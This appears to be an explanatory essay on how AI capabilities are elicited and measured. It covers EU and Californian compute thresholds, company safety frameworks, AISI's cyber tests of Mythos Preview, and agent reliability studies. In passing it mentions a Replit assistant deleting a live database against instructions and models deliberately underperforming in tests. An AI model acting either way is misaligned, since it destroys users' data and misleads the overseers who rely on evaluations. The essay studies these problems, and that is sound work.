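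The Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations (single calculations) to train it, so regulators can decide who has to run tests without waiting for test results. The European Commission can designate models below that threshold as posing systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model poses no such risk.

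Training computation is a good guide to ability only if developers improve their models mainly by training them for longer or making them larger. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that this condition stopped holding in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model that did better the longer it reasoned about a question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, though its training almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in a California bill that the governor vetoed the same month.

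The EU's presumption has the same gap, because it counts the computation used to make a model's weights but not the computation used to run them. UK AISI's cyber tests showed that extra tokens can greatly raise what a model achieves, so a model below the threshold could outperform one above it if its user gives it more tokens.

Even training computation is hard to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should include the computation used to generate artificial training data, or to repeat part of a run that failed. If a model keeps learning after release, all the computation its users pay for might count as training. Post-training used to take about 1% of total training computation, but by mid-2025 industry observers estimated its share at 10% to 20%.

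These flaws matter little for the largest models, which exceed the threshold by any count. They matter more for small models that people run with large budgets, and for systems that combine many small models, because the developers may never have to run the tests.

A different part of the Act covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff. This classification depends on a system's purpose, not on how much computation went into its model. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for these systems to December 2027 and August 2028. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules for general-purpose models applied to new models from August 2025, and the Commission was due to start enforcing them a year later.

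### Matching both the attacker and the product

The EU's most detailed instructions for evaluators are in the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), one chapter of a longer code for general-purpose AI. This chapter concerns only the few companies that make the most advanced models. The European Commission describes the code as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the AI Act, but a company that doesn't sign it has to demonstrate compliance some other way.

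The chapter uses "model" broadly. Versions with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards all count as versions of one model, although many of them are different systems built on the same weights. When a company assesses risk, it has to consider its most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and any version that many people use, so testing only the public chatbot would not be enough.

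Appendix 3.2 sets the standard for elicitation. Evaluators must use "at least state-of-the-art techniques", which may include more inference compute, better scaffolds and tools, prompt engineering and fine-tuning. They must do enough to meet two minimum requirements:

- They must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in the scenario they are assessing. This refers to an attacker's reach.
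- They must "match the expected use context", for instance with an equivalent scaffold or the same access to tools. This refers to the system in use.

In the notation used earlier, E has to contain the configurations an attacker could build as well as those the company or its customers are likely to use. Suppose a company worries about a novice who can't program, but plans to sell its model inside a coding agent with a command line and a budget of 10 million tokens. If evaluators tested the model only with the plain prompts a novice could write, they would miss the capability the agent adds, which the novice could get by buying the agent. The requirement also covers products that other companies have built on similar models, if the developer knows of them and can't rule out a similar use of its own model.

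The Code of Practice lets the company decide how much skill and money to assume an attacker has, so that assumption can still determine the result. For the separate purpose of protecting model weights from theft, the Code describes an attacker roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. A company could reasonably assume the same group when it tests for misuse, since people who put that much time and money into stealing a model would presumably also put some effort into using it.

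The chapter also says evaluators should have access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, enough computation for long and repeated runs, and engineers who can fix bugs or refusals that would artificially lower scores. It treats 20 working days as an appropriate minimum for evaluating most risks, but gives no minimum number of tokens.

Companies also have to set danger levels in advance and keep a safety margin below them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the margin must allow for under-elicitation, abilities that emerge after the test, and people who get around the safeguards. Between full assessments, companies run lighter tests at trigger points, which can depend on inference compute and affordances. The code therefore covers some of what the Act's presumption does not, but only for models that the Act classifies as posing systemic risk.

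One exemption could let companies skip independent outside testing of under-elicited models. It applies when a company can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, which requires, among other conditions, that the new model score no higher on a set of light-weight benchmarks. But newer models tend to gain more from large token budgets, so two models with equal scores on a quick test may differ widely on a long one. The company must also leave a margin for uncertainty and know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. These conditions help, but the company won't know about an ability that nobody has elicited.

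### Whose gain counts in company thresholds

Company frameworks are older than these rules and, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, served as a foundation for them. The table gives examples of danger thresholds from the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* and from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

| Threshold | Decisive words | What they refer to |
|---|---|---|
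| Anthropic, known chemical and biological weapons | "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" | What people with little expertise could do with the AI |
| Anthropic, sabotage by an AI | "extensive access to sensitive assets" | A system in use, with its permissions |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry (High) | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices | How much a novice gains |
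| OpenAI, cybersecurity (Critical) | "tool-augmented model" | The weights plus tools, working without human help |
| OpenAI, AI self-improvement (High) | "every OpenAI researcher" | The effect on work inside the company |

Whether a model meets Anthropic's sabotage threshold depends on how it is used as well as on its weights. The same model might meet the threshold while helping to train its successor inside the company but fall well short of it in an app that writes birthday poems.

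OpenAI first tries to measure "the full extent of model capabilities". If a model reaches a High threshold, the company then assesses how likely severe harm is when the model is deployed with safeguards, and releases it only if the safeguards reduce the risk enough. If a model reaches a Critical threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

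OpenAI and Anthropic both measure some kinds of help against a past baseline. OpenAI's threshold for novices compares the model with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons gives a world with only the best AI of 2023 as an example baseline. A model could therefore cross these thresholds even if every rival's chatbot gave the same dangerous help. The EU's definition instead uses a standard that rises as the leading models improve. Fixed baselines also make thresholds harder to test. The laboratory trial with novices compared models with the internet of 2025, so it doesn't directly measure uplift over OpenAI's 2021 baseline.

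#### From fixed margins to arguments

Anthropic once required its tests to use 1% of computation for elicitation and leave a buffer for a sixfold scale-up. In October 2024 the company replaced these numerical rules with a requirement to "match expected efforts of potential adversaries" and to estimate informally how further progress would change the results. Anthropic explained that specific methods go out of date and that the science couldn't yet support a precise buffer.

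The company also had trouble following the old rules. In its policy's change log, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its evaluations before October 2024 lacked basic techniques, such as step-by-step reasoning and choosing the best of several answers. It judged the risk low that it had seriously underestimated its models. In one field, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer.

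By May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to keep its existing safeguards if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the policy's thresholds. The July 2026 version names no fixed set of evaluations. It recommends that a developer make a strong argument that people won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using its products or stealing its model weights. Such an argument has to cover both effective and latent capability.

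An outsider with the right records could check whether a company had used 1% of its computation for elicitation. But 1% of the computation in a large training run might be far more than a lone attacker could obtain, and using it on poor prompts would prove little. Matching an attacker's effort is a more relevant standard, but readers then have to trust the company's assumptions about the attacker.

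OpenAI's policy of estimating what the adversary in its threat model could extract has the same strength and weakness. ailabwatch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound. If a model deliberately underperforms in tests, the framework lets the company either find an elicitation method that overcomes the problem or assume a cautious upper bound on what the model would have scored.

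Google DeepMind's 2025 framework sets an alert threshold below each critical level. The gap is based on the time between tests and should be wide enough that a test triggers the alert before a model reaches the critical level.

A company can also decide to act because its tests are inconclusive. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" Critical ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI had lost confidence that Astra fell short of the Critical threshold, though it had not shown that Astra could do everything the threshold describes. This is a more cautious standard than requiring proof that a model has reached the threshold. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company later paused its largest planned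 reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared a new version of the framework.

### A threshold that future models can meet

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is the least like a test of particular weights. A company's models can meet it in either of two ways, the first of which is being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. This criterion describes a latent capability whose budget, B, is set in money.

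The other way is for AI progress to speed up dramatically. Anthropic counts this as having happened if "we observe or expect" progress at double the normal rate and the automation of research is plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling the rate means getting two years of progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use 3 times as much computation and get 3 times as much out of each unit, a 9-fold gain. A single year would then have to bring about an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) to count as double.

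Under the July 2026 revision, the threshold would not be met if other sources of progress stopped and AI tools only kept the field moving at its old pace, even though the tools would be making a very large difference. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of a process in which AI speeds up AI research and the faster research produces still better AI.

Tests of existing models were already becoming less conclusive. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the version of the threshold then in force, but said that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

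In an amended filing for investors on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. The statement is therefore a forecast, and no test of existing weights could confirm or refute it on its own. It doesn't mean that any Claude model then in use could replace the company's researchers.

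A good reason to let a forecast count is that if the company waited until it had observed double the normal rate, the acceleration would already be well under way before the stronger protections applied. But outsiders can't rerun a forecast as they can a test, so they would need to see the data and assumptions behind it.

Rules written for particular models are also hard to apply to a forecast. Under the July policy, a model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it crosses this threshold. Anthropic must then get an outside review of any risk report that covers the model, if the public version is so heavily redacted that readers couldn't judge the conclusions. The policy doesn't make clear which existing model, if any, counts as highly capable when the company meets the threshold because of models it expects to build.

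### What companies disclose about elicitation

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on AI risk, compared what eight companies had published about elicitation with the requirements of Appendix 3.2. It found nothing on elicitation from five of them (Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba). The table summarises the results for the other three.

| Company and model | Attempts and budget | Scaffolds and tools | Changes to the weights |
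|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Flexible token limits in cyber tests, five attempts in a virology test | Tools in biology and cyber tests | Versions trained only to be helpful, in tests on weapons of mass destruction |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | 12 attempts in cyber tests | Tools in cyber tests, scaffolds in unspecified tests | Versions trained only to be helpful, in unspecified tests |
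| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 to 50 attempts in cyber tests | Scaffolds in cyber, machine-learning and deception tests | None mentioned |

Companies' scores are hard to compare because they allow very different numbers of attempts. A model with a 5% chance of solving a challenge on each independent attempt has a 23% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts, 46% in 12 and 92% in 50.

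In its entry, Google DeepMind reported 43 runs of 45 minutes and 16 runs of two hours for tests of machine-learning research. The short runs and the long runs each total about 32 hours.

A company that publishes nothing about elicitation may still have done it well. But three of the five companies that published nothing about it (Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai) had released the weights of the models in the comparison. For those models, readers most needed to know how thoroughly the developer had tested the worst case. Z.ai has since helped write the framework by Tse and colleagues, which calls for that kind of test.

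Under newer rules, regulators may get more of this information than the public does. Companies that sign the Code of Practice must give the EU's AI Office a detailed description of their evaluations if it asks, but the summaries they publish need only include "high-level descriptions" of the results. Anthropic now promises a risk report every three to six months that includes the results of its capability tests. It can remove sensitive details from the public version but must disclose that it did.

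### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the law cover the companies that build the most advanced models instead of trying to pick out dangerous models. Their sample wording applies to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research into general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The duties would extend to everything the company does that could be dangerous, including how it tests models, guards its secrets and uses AI internally.

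They argue in part that a powerful AI system may not have one model whose capability a regulator could measure. They imagine a developer with two models: a highly skilled agent that knows nothing secret about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has that knowledge. Each might pass a test alone, and the danger would appear only when somebody connected them. Similarly, hundreds of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large model, even if each was trained with too little computation for the law to cover it.

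If the law applied only once a company had found a dangerous ability, the company would have a reason not to look for one. A trigger based on spending removes that reason, because the law then covers the company regardless of its test results.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks. American law regulates banks largely as institutions because their products change quickly and a failure in the firm can make a safe product risky overnight. It makes more sense to approve medicines separately, since a medicine stays much the same after it leaves the factory.

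The main objection is that spending is also a proxy for danger, and a poor one for anyone who builds on other people's work. A small firm could download published weights, fine-tune them for hacking and add a better scaffold for a tiny fraction of $1 billion. The law would not cover that firm, even if its system were more dangerous than anything the large companies sold. As computation gets cheaper, more firms will be able to do this. Lowering the limit would cover some of them, but also many harmless businesses that the proposal is meant to exempt.

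Ball and Ramakrishnan, who don't want company-based rules to be the only ones, would reply that they are concerned with new kinds of risk, which are likely to appear first at the companies that spend most. This is a good reason to use spending to decide who must look for new dangers, but a weak reason to rely on it once the danger is known and the weights are public. A spending threshold also doesn't specify what evaluators at a covered company should measure, so they would still need something like Appendix 3.2.

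California combines the two approaches in its Transparency in Frontier AI Act of 2025. The law covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Neither threshold depends on how much computation people use when they run the model.

Some companies now keep separate documents for the law and for their own policy. OpenAI (2026) published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how the company complies with California's law and the EU code. Unlike the older *Preparedness Framework*, it depends on the legal compute thresholds. A small model that becomes dangerous with a large inference budget could therefore fall outside the *Frontier Governance Framework* and still cross a threshold in the *Preparedness Framework*.

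## Why evaluators, regulators and critics reach opposite conclusions

A model can fall outside the scope of one safety document and cross a threshold in another because the two documents use different measures. Public arguments about what AI can do often have a similar cause. Someone who has seen a model succeed at a task with a large budget says that AI can do it, someone who has seen a product fail at the task says that it can't, and neither mentions the conditions of the attempt.

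### Four claims with their conditions restored

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. AISI wrote in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model "can exploit systems with weak security posture". However, the model also examined the code of curl, widely used software for transferring data over the internet, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than earlier tools, according to Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

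Other critics point to products. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2025 incident in which an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. According to *Why AI Agents Fail in Production and How to Build Reliable Ones* (Chaney, 2026), nearly 95% of AI pilots never reach production.

The table restates each claim with as much of its model, configuration, budget and success rate as these accounts give.

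| Short claim | Model and configuration | Budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can take over a company's network | Mythos Preview, told to attack a simulated network with no active defenders | 100 million tokens per attempt | 3 of 10 attempts succeeded |
| Mythos is no better than older tools | Mythos Preview, searching code that other AI tools had already searched | No figure | 1 minor flaw, 4 false alarms |
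| AI can't be trusted with real systems | Replit's assistant, with access to a live database | No figure | 1 deletion in an unknown number of uses |
| AI projects fail | No model or configuration | No figure | Nearly 95% never reach production |

The claims about Mythos Preview are compatible. AISI tested whether the model could carry out a long attack on a weak network. The curl result shows how much the model added to earlier searches of some of the most heavily checked code in the world, so it is poor evidence of what the model would find in unsearched code.

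The other two claims can't be completed in this way. One deletion proves that Replit's product could delete a database, but doesn't show how often it would. A company may also drop a pilot because of cost, legal worries or a change of plan, so the 95% can't be turned into a success rate for any model.

Even AISI's well-labelled result is imprecise, because three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The model's name was also too vague, since AISI tested two checkpoints, or saved versions, of Mythos Preview while it was still changing. AISI first reported that Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment, but Epoch AI's review cites a later AISI result in which it did so in 3 of 10 attempts. Both reports were correct because they described different checkpoints. According to The Decoder's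 *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, the later checkpoint also finished the attack on the company network in 6 of 10 attempts, though the difference from the earlier checkpoint's 3 of 10 could easily be chance.

The two checkpoints also explain part of a public argument about whether Anthropic had exaggerated. Sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many cyber tests and had launched without causing a catastrophe. Epoch AI found that some of those comparisons used the weaker checkpoint and others used tests on which both models were already close to the maximum score. When it combined about fifteen benchmarks, the version Anthropic gave its partners was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5).

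That still leaves a disagreement about facts. The benchmarks mostly measure how well a model exploits a flaw, and nobody had a comparable test of how well it finds one. Among 21 organisations, recorded serious flaws exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic's programme offered these partners up to $100 million in model credits, so they may have found more flaws simply because they searched harder. To find out, someone would have to give an older model and Mythos Preview the same budget on the same code.

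### What 18,574 papers tested

The same problem appears on a larger scale in academic papers. *Frontier Lag*, by David Gringras and Misha Salahshoor, used an AI model to sort 112,303 research records from 2022 to early 2026 and identified 18,574 papers that evaluated language models on practical work in fields such as medicine, law, education and coding. It compared the best model in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of the test, using Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and sets GPT-5 at 150.

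The model in the median paper was 10.45 points behind the leading models, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap between models in papers and leading models grew by about 4 points a year. Leading models improved by about 12.5 points a year over much of that period, so the models in papers improved about two thirds as fast.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the assumed test dates. Only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text gave a date for their tests. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. The median gap was 14.84 points if they assumed no delay between testing and publication, and 3.83 points if they assumed a year. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a usable score, the median gap was 3.52 points.

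Many papers also say only that they tested "ChatGPT", which the audit counts as GPT-3.5 Turbo. If every such paper had used the best model ChatGPT offered at the time, the median gap would fall to 2.21 points. Papers lagged behind the leading models under every assumption, but the 10.45-point gap is one estimate from a wide range.

The findings about wording depend less on dates. Of the abstracts, 52.5% drew conclusions about AI in general instead of the models tested, and this became more common over time. Among papers on models with a reasoning mode, only 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts stated whether the researchers had switched it on. Of 3,052 full texts, 36 reported every setting that applied.

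Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate the result with an invented medical study. Its researchers test GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, without reasoning, tools or web search. They conclude in the abstract that language models fail at diagnosis, and a newspaper reports that AI fails at it. A doctor who reads either the abstract or the news story would reasonably conclude that no current model can help.

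Gringras and Salahshoor expected papers with negative conclusions to have larger gaps but found no clear difference, so papers reporting failures aren't necessarily more outdated than others. They also reran none of the studies, so nobody knows how many conclusions a newer model would overturn. And if a hospital still uses an old model, its doctors need to know about that model.

#### How small losses multiply

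A test can understate a model's capability in several ways at once. Suppose nine weaknesses, such as a poor prompt or a missing tool, each reduce measured performance to 90% of what it would otherwise be. If their effects multiply, the test shows 0.9⁹, or about 39%, of what the model could do. At 95% each, it shows about 63%.

*Frontier Lag* applies this to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. It starts with Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% and makes nine downgrades, which lower the score to 9.9%. That final figure is calculated, since nobody ran the weakest configuration. Only three of the downgrades come from measurements on the same benchmark, and each of those also changes the model. For example, the step for a worse scaffold keeps 53% of the score but also replaces Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The step for removing tools is an estimate that compares a Claude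 model with OpenAI's GPT-4o, so part of that loss is probably due to the change of model too.

Multiplication also assumes that the factors are independent. If a scaffold helps only because it gives the model a command line, and removing either one halves the score, then removing both also halves it, whereas multiplying the two effects would give a quarter of the original score. Other weaknesses can make each other worse, as when a small token budget ends a run before a complicated scaffold has finished. The 39% example is a good reason to expect that several modest shortcomings can add up to a large one, but the figure is not an estimate for any real study.

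### Safety and reliable use

Some critics would object to asking what a model can do even if every test were fully documented. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argue that whether an AI is safe depends mostly on where and how people use it.

Their clearest example is phishing, in which a criminal's email persuades someone to open a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline, and only the web page behind the link is malicious. The model writing the email has no access to that page, so the only way to guarantee that it refuses every phishing request is to have it refuse to write emails at all. Similarly, a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context later.

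Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse should be outside the model, such as email scanners and lists of malicious sites. They think red teams should find out what new attacks a model makes possible, so that defenders can prepare, rather than ask whether people can misuse it, which they always can. They also want evaluators to measure marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond that of existing models and other technology. They allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them.

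Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures make sense for the model and others for the system or its surroundings, and that a blanket rule against either is unhelpful. Cullen's argument is stronger here. The phishing argument shows that a model can't always recognise misuse, but a developer that restricts who can use the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, doesn't need the model to judge each request.

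The rest of the argument fits well with measuring latent capability. A red team that wants to give early warning of new attacks must find out what the weights can do with good tools and a large budget. After testing Mythos Preview, AISI advised organisations to install security updates, control access and keep logs, all of which are defences outside the model.

#### Doing it once and doing it every time

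Kapoor and Narayanan also worked on the study by Rabanser and colleagues, which separates how often an agent succeeds from how dependable it is. The researchers tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. They ran every task five times, then reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made some tools fail. They also asked each agent how confident it was.

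Over about two years of releases, accuracy rose much faster than reliability, which improved moderately on customer service tasks and barely on the assistant tasks. Agents often solved a task on one run and failed it on another. Most handled broken tools well, but many did worse after a harmless change of wording. Newer models were better at judging their overall success rate, though on the assistant tasks they were no better at telling which of their answers were wrong.

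An agent that succeeds on 80% of independent attempts at a task has only a 33% chance of succeeding five times in a row. That is too low for a company that lets the agent issue refunds without supervision, but an attacker may need only one success. So 3 successes in 10 is alarming when the task is attacking a network, even though the same rate would be far too low for a commercial product.

One of the study's measures, consistency, is (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on a task. An agent that always fails gets the best possible score, 1, and one that succeeds half the time gets 0. A model's consistency therefore falls when it improves from never solving a hard task to solving it half the time. Consistency rises again with further improvement, reaching 0.96 at a success rate of 99%. Some of the apparent lack of progress may come from models that have begun to solve tasks they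 used to fail every time.

That doesn't explain the trouble with reworded instructions, which the study measures as a drop in accuracy. The study also used only one scaffold for each set of tasks, and an agent with a better one might check its work and fail less often. The study is good evidence that a high score doesn't make an agent fit to work unsupervised, but much weaker evidence about what a determined attacker could achieve.

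### Too much elicitation or too little

Critics accuse evaluators of exaggerating danger by testing models in conditions that no customer will have. AISI gave Mythos Preview access to the network it was to attack, which had no active defenders, and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. Anthropic says cybersecurity evaluations normally run without the safeguards that come with released models. Readers will overestimate the danger if they assume the result describes Anthropic's products or what would happen to a well-run bank.

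Other critics accuse evaluators of doing too little. AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens while the model was still making progress, and expected it to do better with a larger token budget. AISI also reported on the model when it was a few weeks old, before outsiders had time to build better scaffolds for it. If a government bases its limits on such results, models may already have exceeded those limits.

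Both criticisms can be true of the same test. AISI's result probably understates how often Mythos Preview could take over the simulated network and overstates how often it could take over a well-defended one. These errors don't cancel out, because they concern different targets. Testing with more tokens and better scaffolds would reduce the first error, and adding realistic defences would reduce the second. AISI wrote that it could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems, and it plans tests with active monitoring and a response to intrusions.

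The claim that evaluators elicit too little of a system's ability can also be too broad. The Decoder reported AISI's work on token budgets under a headline about AI agents in general, although larger budgets had revealed much more ability in hacking than in medicine.

### What each group has to answer for

The main job of an institute that tests AI models is to warn of dangerous ones, and failing to do so harms it more than a warning that proves too cautious. It therefore has good reason to report the best performance it can get from a model. It also needs to stay credible, so it has reason to list the limits of its tests.

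A software maintainer is responsible for one project and has to read every report of a flaw, including the false ones. The maintainer wants to know how many real flaws a new tool finds that earlier tools missed. A manager who buys an AI customer-service agent will be blamed for its mistakes, so the manager cares about its worst runs as well as its average.

Academic researchers have to satisfy reviewers, who expect a careful method and a clear result. They may also have small budgets and wait months for publication. These pressures could explain why researchers test older and cheaper models, but Gringras and Salahshoor didn't measure the causes.

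Regulators need rules they can apply to many companies and defend in court, so they favour quantities they can check in records. The EU can presume that a model has "high-impact capabilities" based on how much computation its developer used to train it, before anyone tests it. If this presumption is restated in the same form as the claims in the table, it has no configuration, inference budget or success rate. It can be legally correct even if a critic finds that every product built on the model works badly.

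Developers have mixed incentives. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a developer gains from finding a dangerous answer that it can train the model not to give. It gains much less from building the strongest possible hacking system around its own model, because it may discover a danger it can't fix and then have to admit to releasing the model anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want outsiders to lead this kind of testing, though they warn that outsiders' funding can bias them too. Since 2024, stronger safety policies have given developers some reason to look harder, but reporting a serious danger may still delay a product. Reporting an impressive ability can also be good publicity, which is why sceptics doubted Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview.

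This helps readers predict which number a group will publish and decide which one to ask for next, but it doesn't show that any particular number is wrong.

### What better labels would settle

Precise labels would end many of these disputes. Nobody needs to argue over whether Mythos Preview can complete Cooling Tower once they know that AISI tested two versions. Similarly, a company describing its product and an evaluator who has tested the weights without safeguards don't need to argue once they know they are describing different things.

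Other disputes need new evidence. Experiments, unlike labels, could show whether Mythos Preview finds more flaws per dollar than older models and how it would do against active defenders.

Disagreements about forecasts are harder to settle, because two people could agree on every test result and still disagree about how quickly attackers will adopt a model, how soon companies will install updates, and how far the cost of an attack will fall. Epoch AI expects that if abilities like those of Mythos became widely available, organisations would have to fix flaws much faster to avoid a large rise in successful attacks. Sceptics are reassured by the quiet launch of GPT-5.5. Both sides can state their predictions in advance and check them later.

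Disagreements about values would remain even then. A model can't tell whether the person in an intimate image has consented to it, just as it can't tell whether an email is for phishing. Narayanan and Kapoor think it worthwhile for a model to refuse all requests for nude images but hard to justify refusing all requests for emails. The two cases differ in how much people would lose from a refusal.

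Who should pay for defences outside the model is also a question of values, so measuring capability won't settle it. These defences put costs on email providers, hospitals and everyone who has to check whether a video is real, while developers collect the profits. Narayanan and Kapoor believe developers have a moral duty to bear some of those costs, but see no legal way to make them do so.

### Reporting rules and their costs

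The simplest proposal is a checklist. Gringras and Salahshoor's, called VERSIO-AI, has 13 items, including the date of the test, the tools, the scaffold, the prompts and the number of runs. They want journals to reject a paper without review if it omits any of three:

- the exact version of the model;
- whether the paper is about the best AI available, the models people commonly use, or one tier of model;
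- whether reasoning was on, if the model has such a mode.

This would take about 500 characters, or two sentences. In the invented medical study, naming GPT-4o mini and its missing tools would stop most readers from drawing conclusions about all AI. The proposal is still unsettled, since its separate specification makes the test date a ground for rejection but leaves out two of these three items. A checklist also can't detect poor work, because researchers can describe a bad prompt in full and still underestimate the model.

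A capability curve costs more because it requires a large token budget. AISI paid about $10 on average for an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens. At that rate, five attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost about $5,000. Many university groups could afford that for one model, but not for every new release.

Measuring reliability requires repeating each task rather than running it for longer. Rabanser and colleagues' procedure requires at least a dozen runs of each task, while an ordinary benchmark may need only one. They suggest holding agents to a higher standard of reliability the more independently they act. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be a useful assistant when someone checks its work but unacceptable when nobody does.

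If journals required large-budget tests of the newest models, well-funded groups with close ties to AI companies might do most of the research. Gringras and Salahshoor therefore want funders to pay for access to models and to make grants conditional on full reporting. They haven't estimated how much either measure would help. Requiring only accurate labels would be fairer to small groups, because a study of an old model is still useful if its conclusions are limited to that model.

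Evaluators could also publish transcripts of their tests. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested how much information a score leaves out. The researchers used only questions that the best earlier models had all answered correctly, and only the new models' correct answers, so scores could not separate the models. A language model then compared transcripts in pairs, and the researchers used its judgements to predict how well each new model would do on harder questions. Their error was 5.3 times smaller than if they had assumed every new model was as good as the average earlier one. But language models from late 2024, when used as judges, underestimated the first reasoning models, so the method can fail when models change most.

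Publishing the full transcript of a successful cyberattack could help criminals, and future models might learn the answers to a test from published solutions. Companies also often withhold their models' reasoning. When the researchers removed it from the transcripts, the prediction error rose three- to fourfold in coding, cybersecurity and science.
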